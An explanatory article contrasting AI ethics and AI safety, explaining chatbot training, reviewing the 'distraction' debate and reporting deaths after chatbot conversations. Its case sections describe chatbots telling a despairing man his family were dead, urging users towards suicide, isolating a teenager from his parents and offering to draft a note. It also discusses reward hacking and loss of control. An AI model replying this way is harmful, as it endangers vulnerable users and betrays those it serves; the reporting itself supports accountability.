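# AI ethics, AI safety and the harm done by deployed chatbots

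## What AI ethics and AI safety study, and how a chatbot is built

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and policy concerned with the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics study fairness, accountability and consent, and how existing AI systems affect the people who use them or are subject to their decisions. People in AI safety study how to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously, including the extreme case in which humans lose control of them.

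For years AI ethics worked from examples of biased scoring software, and AI safety from imagined superintelligent machines. Chatbots have given the two fields a shared example. IMD's *Four ways to ensure your AI products and tools are ethical*, an article from a Swiss business school, describes the death by suicide of a Belgian man who had been talking to a chatbot created by Chai Research. His widow says the chatbot encouraged him, though her account does not establish the cause. Many other people might be at risk. UnHerd (2025) reported that OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Whether a chatbot encouraging a despairing user is an ethics problem, a safety problem or both depends on what each field counts as the cause of a harm, and on the steps by which a company turns text into a chatbot.

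### Two ways of explaining a harm

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts AI papers by field, defines AI ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. It defines AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control.

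Under these definitions, research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it studies bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that research on race falls under ethics partly because of how the two fields are defined. A death after chatbot conversations would be hard to classify, because harm to a person points to ethics, but a capable system may also have worked against the person it was supposed to serve, which points to safety.

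AI safety and AI ethics are easier to tell apart by the causes they assign to failures than by the topics they study. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to the institutions around the system and the inequities it carries forward.

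| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Whom does the system harm, who decided to use it, and who answers for it? | Why does the system behave as its designers did not intend, and could they still control a more capable one? |
| Typical diagnosis | People and institutions built existing inequities, and their own interests, into the system | Designers gave the system the wrong objective, or it learned the right one badly |
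| Typical remedy | A say for the people affected, institutional rules, regulation | Better objectives, closer oversight, tests of behaviour, tools for inspecting a model's inner workings |
| A chatbot that encourages a despairing user | Why did a company offer it to this person, after which tests and with which warnings? | What in its training made encouragement a likely reply? |

Both fields use the word "alignment". *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes it as ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions, often in a mathematical form. A system is misaligned when it pursues, or acts as if it pursued, something other than what the people it should serve want or need. It need not have desires for this to happen. Many bad outputs are not misalignment. A chatbot that gives a wrong helpline number because it has no reliable record of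 the right one cannot do better, which makes this a capability failure. It is misalignment if training rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with users and it therefore agrees with a user that his situation is hopeless.

"Want or need" can mean several things, though. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that talk of alignment glosses over whether a system should match people's goals, their interests, the preferences they state or the preferences their behaviour reveals. If a user in despair asks a chatbot for agreement and comes back every night to get it, the chatbot matches both his stated and his revealed preferences, but it may leave him worse off. Bristow and colleagues also warn that "misalignment" can be a technical euphemism for something that has damaged a person's life.

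### Where the two agendas come from

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces research on fairness to the data-mining community of the 2000s and, before that, to worries about bias in computer systems. In *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, which announced a workshop for December 2014, Hardt and Barocas described growing anxieties about the use of machine learning in employment, healthcare, education and policing. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that estimates for American judges how likely a person is to commit another crime. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) reports the finding that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for African Americans than for white people, meaning that among people who did not go on to reoffend, it flagged African Americans more often. Researchers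 call equal error rates across groups "group fairness" and similar treatment of similar people "individual fairness".

Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, wrote that research on fairness had grown from a few papers into a major subfield, but that researchers had not settled what fairness should mean. The conference now called ACM FAccT (for fairness, accountability and transparency) first met in New York in February 2018 and brought lawyers and social scientists together with computer scientists. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, reviewed the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and concluded that quantitative work on fairness had displaced discussion of policy and governance. At that time, the field's main conference therefore offered more on how to measure an unfair score than on who may release a product to whom,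 which is a question raised by deaths involving chatbots.

AI safety began with concerns about machines that did not yet exist. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, so people had to work out how to align it before building it. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and lead to human extinction. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills people to make more paperclips. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that the example is meant to show that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one.

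Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, brought the subject down to ordinary machine learning. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and they set out five problems with the help of an imaginary cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because its reward covers only the cleaning.
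- Reward hacking: the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot cannot ask about every object it finds, so it has to learn from rare answers which ones to throw away.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, it must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it brings habits from a factory floor into an office, where they do damage.

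In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues list fairness, privacy and policy as related topics and call research on them urgent, so they did not cut AI safety off from AI ethics. They also wrote that systems that simply output a recommendation to a human user typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm, a claim that looks weaker now than it did then. Häggström argues that a system that produces only text can still act on the world through people, by deceiving or manipulating them. He has a power-seeking AI in mind, but a chatbot that encouraged a user to harm himself would also be acting through a person, even if it had no hidden plan.

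### Why "near-term" and "long-term" draw the line badly

People often separate the fields by time, assigning near-term problems to ethics and long-term ones to safety. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that this distinction lumps together four separate dimensions, each a matter of degree: capabilities (whether a researcher looks at today's systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (whether they are immediate or far in the future), certainty (how well people understand the problem) and extremity (how large the harm could be).

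In practice, an issue can be near-term on one dimension and long-term on another. A scoring system already in use, for example, is a current capability, but it might entrench an injustice for generations. People who sort issues into only near-term and long-term are apt to overlook such cases. This division also leads people to misread each other's arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who answered Bostrom with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon.

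A death linked to a chatbot falls at different points on the four dimensions. The system is already in use. The impact on the user and the family is immediate, though the effects of very many people confiding in chatbots could take years to appear. The death is certain, but the chatbot's part in it may be much less certain. A single death is far smaller in scale than extinction, but the same product may be talking to a great many people in a similar state.

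Häggström wants to drop the two labels for a different reason. The forecast he considers the most respected of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He argues that it is confusing to call something "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade. He says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, and his argument is only as strong as the forecasts. The four dimensions do not depend on any forecast, so they are a firmer basis for dropping the labels. Bristow and colleagues add that bias and discrimination will not go away in the near term either, and that the labels are loaded. "Long-term" flatters the people it describes as farsighted, while "near-term" can make the others sound short-sighted, which does not help settle the fields' dispute over attention and money.

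AI ethics and AI safety differ even when the timing of harms is set aside. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed 3,555 papers from the two fields. Both sets of papers raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but the ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do. The difference is largely in how certain the harm is, and reported deaths move chatbot harm from something people anticipate towards something they investigate.

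### How a chatbot comes about, and who chooses what

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, looked for a keyword such as "mother" and returned a reply that a person had written in advance to go with it. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which compose each reply a piece at a time. The companies' employees don't write these replies, but they make decisions at several points that make a given reply more or less likely.

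Building a chatbot starts with pretraining. Engineers collect a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and train the model to predict the next word (strictly the next token, a word or part of one). After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right words more probable. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a recipe, a leaflet on depression or a forum thread in which strangers agree that life is pointless. Its developers choose which text to train it on. In *What Should We Do About Chatbots?*, Harcourt, who directs an ethics institute at Oxford, mentions a proposal for specialist therapy chatbots, such as Slingshot AI's Ash, that learn from expert advice instead of whatever is on the web. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) also distinguishes Ash as a product designed only for psychological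 support, but finds that the evidence on whether chatbots help with mental health is still limited.

A pretrained model is poor at conversation. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because pages of questions exist on the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of example conversations that show the behaviour they want. They decide what a good answer to "I can't see the point any more" looks like, which could include sympathy, a question in return, a helpline number, or some mixture. The examples push the model towards the answer they prefer.

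The model then learns from ratings, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare replies to the same message and mark the better one. Developers use many of these judgments to train a second model to predict which reply a rater would prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with the second model. Some developers have another AI model do part of the rating by applying a written list of principles. The company picks the raters, writes their guidelines, and decides whether a user's thumbs-up also counts. Bo and colleagues note that the method treats the human as a training signal instead of the subject of research. A rater can prefer the warmer, more agreeable reply without anyone having to study how a month of such replies affects a lonely person.

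The model now has habits but no fixed character. The operator, meaning the company that trains or adapts a chatbot and offers it to the public, supplies a character by placing written instructions ahead of the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. These instructions can set a name, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. For a companion chatbot, which plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, they might describe a devoted lover. One company can write such a persona for a model that another company trained, so that both influence every reply. Users can also shape the character. Raicu's *Chatbots and Agency* presents a case in which a user personalised a chatbot by selecting among options that its developer offered.

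Many operators add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. If a filter detects signs of suicidal intent, it can block the reply, show a crisis line's number or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. Someone has to decide how strong the signs must be before the filter acts. A low threshold interrupts people who only wanted to talk about a bereavement, but raising it makes the filter miss more people in danger. Harcourt called for better guardrails after a BBC report on two teenagers who had seemingly taken their own lives because of their interactions with chatbots.

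A chatbot also includes the app around the model. The app's designers decide whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, whether it messages a user who has stayed away, whether it suggests a break after three hours, and how it checks a user's age. Features like these can raise engagement (how long and how often people use the product), which companies often treat as a measure of success. They may also contribute to emotional over-reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for comfort or advice to the point of harm. Bo and colleagues count this among the harms that people experience directly from AI.

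Releasing a chatbot is a separate decision, in which the operator settles which tests it must pass first, who may use it, and which limits and warnings go with it. The law may require more or less at this stage, depending on how it classifies the product. According to IMD, the chatbot in the Belgian case counted as low risk under the European Union's draft AI regulation.

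## The dispute over whether one agenda distracts from the other

The Belgian man's death became news in March 2023. Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI companies to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Prominent people in AI ethics attacked the letter for putting speculative dangers ahead of harms that companies were already causing. Bristow and colleagues say this exchange made the tension between the two communities more widely known.

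The tension was already visible in November 2022, when Scott Aaronson described it in a talk. Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, had just taken a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean fronts in the Monty Python film. Häggström thinks the quip is exaggerated but sadly has some truth in it.

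Emily Bender, a linguist and a leading critic of the March letter, objects even to the word "schism". In a post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, she argues that the word wrongly implies AI ethics and AI safety were once a single field. The separate origins of the two fields mostly support her argument.

The main dispute is over the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) draws attention and money away from present harms.

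### The argument as its holders make it

The March letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. They did not welcome the citation. In a reply published by the research institute DAIR (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real. But they complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they said included the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few hands.

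DAIR also objected to the letter's language. It argued that talk of powerful digital minds deceives people into thinking a sentient being produces the text, so they trust ChatGPT's output uncritically and hold the machine responsible for what its builders did. If that is right, such talk could add to present harms as well as draw attention from them, because a lonely user who thinks a mind is listening has more reason to take its advice. But the evidence for this is thin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that human-like descriptions may make speculative minds vivid and so add to the distraction, but calls for more empirical work on whether they do.

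Mitchell objected on moral grounds in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." That spring, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, began warning about the technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that other experts had been warning for years about risks that already existed.

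Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that on 30 May more than 350 researchers and executives signed another public warning, a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The journal *Nature* responded with an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the journal's editors comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

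The suspicion about companies has some basis. Häggström, who rejects the distraction argument, concedes that the heads of the leading AI companies signed the May statement while continuing to race ahead. But a company can benefit from a true warning, and its motives are little evidence of whether other signatories, many of them academics, are right.

Most of these replies assert that distraction happens without explaining how, but *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, offers an explanation. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a dramatic subject can crowd out others. Rules designed for one kind of risk may interfere with rules for another. Limits on the open release of AI models, for example, could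 make sense against a runaway system but could hinder transparency or help a monopoly. One of the four writers is a vice president at Google, which complicates the idea that only companies' critics make the distraction argument. The four accept that some research on extinction should continue and object only to making it a global priority. They also grant that talk of rogue superintelligence at least draws policymakers' attention to AI safety.

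AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, took a more moderate position two years later. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote on its behalf, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities). They argued that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other, but not if people treat existential risk as categorically more important.

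Loi and colleagues criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. A longtermist can multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by the number of all future people, and the result will far exceed any harm to people alive now. Loi and colleagues object that the 1 per cent is only an opinion, and that a larger benefit elsewhere cannot cancel out violations of basic rights. They also give an example relevant to chatbots, which is that emotional manipulation of users can be neglected when research on existential risk takes up a substantial part of alignment funding.

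### The replies from AI safety

In a remark that Häggström quotes, Hinton said that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a graver danger than biased systems, but that bias was already doing harm and people had to tackle it urgently. Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later quoted the remark without its last clause. The clause matters because a person can think one danger worse than another without wanting anyone to stop working on the lesser one.

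On the safety side, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that taking extinction seriously is no reason to avoid talking about present harms. Bengio, an AI researcher who signed the March letter, places catastrophic outcomes on a spectrum of harms and risks that people should reduce to protect both human rights and humanity.

Häggström set out to write about two camps accusing each other equally and found that they did not. He claims that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while safety researchers hardly ever object to what ethicists work on, only to being told to be quiet. This is an informed impression from reading the literature and talking with colleagues, not a count, and he places himself nearer to AI safety. The asymmetry may also have an innocent explanation, since people who believe they are losing money and attention have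 more reason to complain than people who are gaining both.

Price answers *Nature* with a general principle about risk, that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a rough benchmark he uses commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He argues that the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone should be no higher than that, so anyone who dismisses the danger has to be extremely sure of being right.

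Richards and colleagues liken arguments like this to Pascal's wager, because a possible loss that is treated as infinite outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5 per cent.

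A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, without invoking infinities or counting future generations. So rejecting longtermism does not remove the problem. The disagreement is over whether the 1 per cent (or the 5) means anything, and whether expected deaths are the right measure. Even if Price is right on both counts, his principle only covers when a risk is too large to ignore, not how to divide a budget, which is what the distraction argument is about.

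Safety concerns are also no longer entirely speculative, because AI agents under test reached real systems in 2026. The International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), however, judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

### A fixed pool or a growing one

Whether the distraction is real is an empirical question, and Häggström offers two possible models. In one, the total attention and money available for AI's effects on society is fixed, so whatever AI safety gains, AI ethics loses. In the other, interest in AI safety leads people to think the whole subject matters, so the total grows and some of the increase goes to AI ethics.

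To illustrate the difference, suppose the pool holds 100 units of money, with 40 going to safety and 60 to ethics, and the amount for safety then rises to 60.

| | Whole pool | Safety | Ethics | Ethics' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Fixed pool | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Growing pool, little spillover | 110 | 60 | 50 | 45% |
| Growing pool, strong spillover | 130 | 60 | 70 | 54% |

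Ethics gains money only if the pool grows by more than safety's gain, here 20 units, so a growing pool alone does not refute the distraction argument. With strong spillover, ethics has more money than before but a smaller share of the total. An ethicist who complains of losing ground and a safety researcher who denies it could therefore both be right about the same accounts.

Evidence of distraction would also have to show that talk of extinction caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk feeds hype and investment, and asks whether the talk caused the investment and whether the investment then distracted anyone from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the pace of development then made more people worry about extinction.

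### What the measurements show

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test. They recruited 10,800 people through an online survey platform for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

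The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms instead rose by 0.18 in the first experiment. They rose by 0.12 in the third, though that result was not statistically significant after adjustment. (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will look significant by luck.)

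One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance, and participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Overall, this is good evidence that a handful of headlines does not make people stop caring about present harms, though it is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage.

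In one of two smaller 2023 studies that Häggström cites, Friedrich surveyed 82 people and varied whether they answered questions about AI safety or AI bias first. Those who began with safety were no less concerned about bias and were more supportive of policies against it (an effect of 0.23). People worried about one also tended to worry about the other (a correlation of 0.28). The sample is tiny, but the direction of the results agrees with the spillover model.

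Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side, looked at what happened after the two letters instead of asking people what they thought. His indicators included:

- Policy: President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British AI summit that November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.
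- Public interest: Google searches for most ethics organisations and their advocates held steady or rose, and the advocates gained followers on Twitter faster than before. Copyright was a possible exception. In his statistical model, more interest in existential risk went with somewhat less interest in copyright.
- Money: the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $0.57 million over five years in 2021.

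Häggström reads these figures as a substantial net gain for AI ethics that year, but warns that they cannot show what caused it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made almost everything to do with AI more prominent, and a foundation may take many months to decide on a grant, so the decision process for the August grant could have begun before either letter.

Some commentators have claimed more than the data support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary from the safety side, treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. But a survey participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a legislature with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant left cannot give both top priority. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction, saying that the experiments count against distraction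 in individuals but leave open whether one agenda diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention from the other.

Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. Open Philanthropy is a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. This funding is evidence of distraction only if some of it would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. If the two fields mostly draw on different donors, as Bender's account of their separate histories might suggest, funding safety may not reduce funding for ethics. Within AI companies, however, research on loss of control and research on emotional manipulation could well compete for the same budget.

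Legislative time is more obviously scarce, and both sides have influenced policymakers. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* credits safety advocates with helping to shape the Biden administration's AI policy. Loi and colleagues describe an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. In Britain, however, the House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit moved away from existential risk, and approves of the shift because resources are limited.

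That shift offers a better test than another survey would. If the fixed-pool model holds for legislation, politicians should have spent more time on present harms once existential risk went down the agenda. They could also have spent less, if they had lost interest in AI's dangers of every kind. The question has become more pressing since the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave their answers in 2024. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly hear warnings of extinction as a safety alarm.

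### The complaint that ethics is hard to engineer

Some people in AI safety complain in turn that the recommendations of AI ethics are hard to turn into engineering. An engineer told that a chatbot should respect its users' dignity, or that the people affected should have a say, still doesn't know which replies to reward in training. Reward hacking is easier to work on, because an engineer can reproduce it in a toy system and check whether a fix works. Fairness researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to settle on a measure of fairness.

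Loi and colleagues accept that values such as dignity and justice are harder to express mathematically, but conclude that a method is bad if it gives these values less weight because they are hard to calculate. Their point is fair, but it doesn't help engineers decide what to do.

Much of what AI ethics recommends is not meant for engineers, though. DAIR asks for a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, which a legislator can draft and a company can obey without any scientific advance. AI safety's central problem is less tractable. Häggström admits that nobody has yet presented a convincing plan for aligning a superintelligent system.

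Richards and colleagues argue that predicting how a superintelligence might manipulate people gives a regulator nothing concrete to do, whereas training people to recognise manipulation, as companies already do against phishing emails, would help now. They still favour continued funding for research on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended, because they expect it to produce useful results soon. A chatbot that had learned from users' ratings to agree with a despairing person would be an obvious subject for that research under either agenda.

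## What is known about deaths after conversations with chatbots

Two deaths are better documented than most. A Belgian man whose death was reported in March 2023 had used a companion chatbot that gave no warning when users talked about suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot with safeguards for such conversations. Most of the evidence in both cases comes from relatives, their lawyers or the companies, all of whom have a stake in how people interpret it.

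### Six weeks with Eliza

The main account of the Belgian case is La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), an interview with the man's widow. The newspaper called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their two young children. Claire would not give the date of her husband's death and said only that it was recent. March 2023, which many accounts give as the month of his death, is the month of the interview.

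Pierre was in his thirties and worked as a researcher in the health sector. About two years before the interview he became anxious about climate change, and the anxiety grew into an obsession. He put his doctorate aside, withdrew from his family, became very religious and came to believe that only technology could avert disaster. Long before he found the chatbot, Claire had pushed him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) also mentions a history of psychological difficulties.

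He then spent six weeks talking morning and evening to Eliza, a character on the Chai app. Claire found the conversations on his computer and phone after he died and let La Libre read them. The newspaper reported that the chatbot went along with almost all his reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about his wife and children, it replied that they were dead. It told him that he loved it more than Claire and that the two of them would live "as one person, in paradise". He proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. In the last exchange, the chatbot asked why he had not acted sooner and whether he still wanted to join it.

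Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) says the chatbot encouraged the man to kill himself, whereas Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* says it did not try to dissuade him.

The Flemish public broadcaster VRT was more cautious still. It had known about the case for weeks and wanted to ask whether Pierre had been ill before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic and whether he was taking medication that can affect behaviour. The expert acting as the family's intermediary called the questions intrusive and sensational, and VRT did not take part in the interview. Its journalist Tim Verheyden wrote that La Libre had published only a very small part of the conversations, that a direct link to the death was hard to prove, and that the extract showed at most that the chatbot did not stop the man. La Libre's account of the earlier crisis partly answers VRT's first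 question and leaves the other two open. Verheyden's reading seems too generous to the chatbot, because promising a man in that state a shared life in paradise goes further than failing to stop him.

The chatbot's model was GPT-J, which the group EleutherAI had released for anyone to use and Chai Research had trained further, partly on human feedback. Some early headlines wrongly blamed ChatGPT, and one of them still appears in AI Incident Database's *Incident 505*. Chai co-founder Thomas Rialan told Vice it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own. Co-founder William Beauchamp said the app had five million users.

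De Standaard's reporters tested the app by creating their own character and posing as a depressed person. The chatbot tried a few times to cheer them up and then urged suicide, and the app displayed no warning. The test shows that Pierre's conversation was not the only one in which the app encouraged suicide, but it doesn't show what part the chatbot's replies played in his death. Rialan answered that the bots were meant to be friends and that Chai had never intended to hurt anyone. Within days the company added a message directing people who mentioned suicide to a support service, but Vice could still get harmful answers about suicide.

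### Adam Raine's months with ChatGPT

Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, found his conversations after his death and sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The fullest version of their case is Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers wrote. It quotes many messages, but it is one side's selection, and what follows is what the parents allege:

- September 2024: Raine starts using ChatGPT for schoolwork, then for questions about universities and careers.
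- Late autumn 2024: he writes about loneliness, anxiety and the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. He says that the thought of suicide calms him. The chatbot sympathises and keeps him talking.
- January 2025: it begins to give him information about methods of suicide.
- March 2025: he uploads photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, and the conversation carries on.
- April 2025: he says that he doesn't want his parents to think they did something wrong. The chatbot replies that this does not mean he owes them survival, and offers to draft a note. He dies five days later, on 11 April.

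The parents also say their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that the chatbot drew him away from his family. He once wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, the chatbot asked him not to, and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you".

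The family gave reporters parts of the transcripts. PolitiFact describes a message from March in which Raine called ChatGPT his only friend, except perhaps for his brother. The chatbot answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The reply was 384 words long, and the lawyers quote 39 of them at the start of their complaint. The rest might make the reply look better or worse.

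OpenAI emphasizes such gaps. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it answered the complaint in court, OpenAI promised to handle these cases with care and respect. According to The Decoder, the company says that the parents chose their extracts selectively, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal. The parents, the company and the court can therefore read the whole record, while everyone else has to rely on what each side discloses.

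The company denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, its filing says that:

- Raine told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, years before he used it.
- He said he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.
- He said he had increased the dose of a medication, and that this had worsened his depression and made him suicidal.
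- He broke OpenAI's terms of service, which forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about suicide.

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and said Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

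Both accounts could be true, since over thousands of messages a chatbot could recommend a helpline a hundred times and also write everything the parents quote. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in WTTW's *Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response* (2025), that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. One could attribute Eliza's replies to a small company that had not prepared for a suicidal user. OpenAI had prepared for one, so Raine's case also raises the question of why those preparations failed.

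### Other cases, by type

**Companion chatbots.** Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that he had become increasingly isolated and that in his final conversations with the chatbot, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, it asked him to "come home" to it as soon as possible. A Colorado family also sued over the death of a 13-year-old girl in November 2023. She had confided in a Character.AI chatbot based on a video-game character. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle lawsuits from families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms.

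Both children, like Pierre, used a chatbot that plays a character. The designers and many users of such a product may want it to give affectionate or possessive replies, which makes it harder to say at what point the chatbot went wrong.

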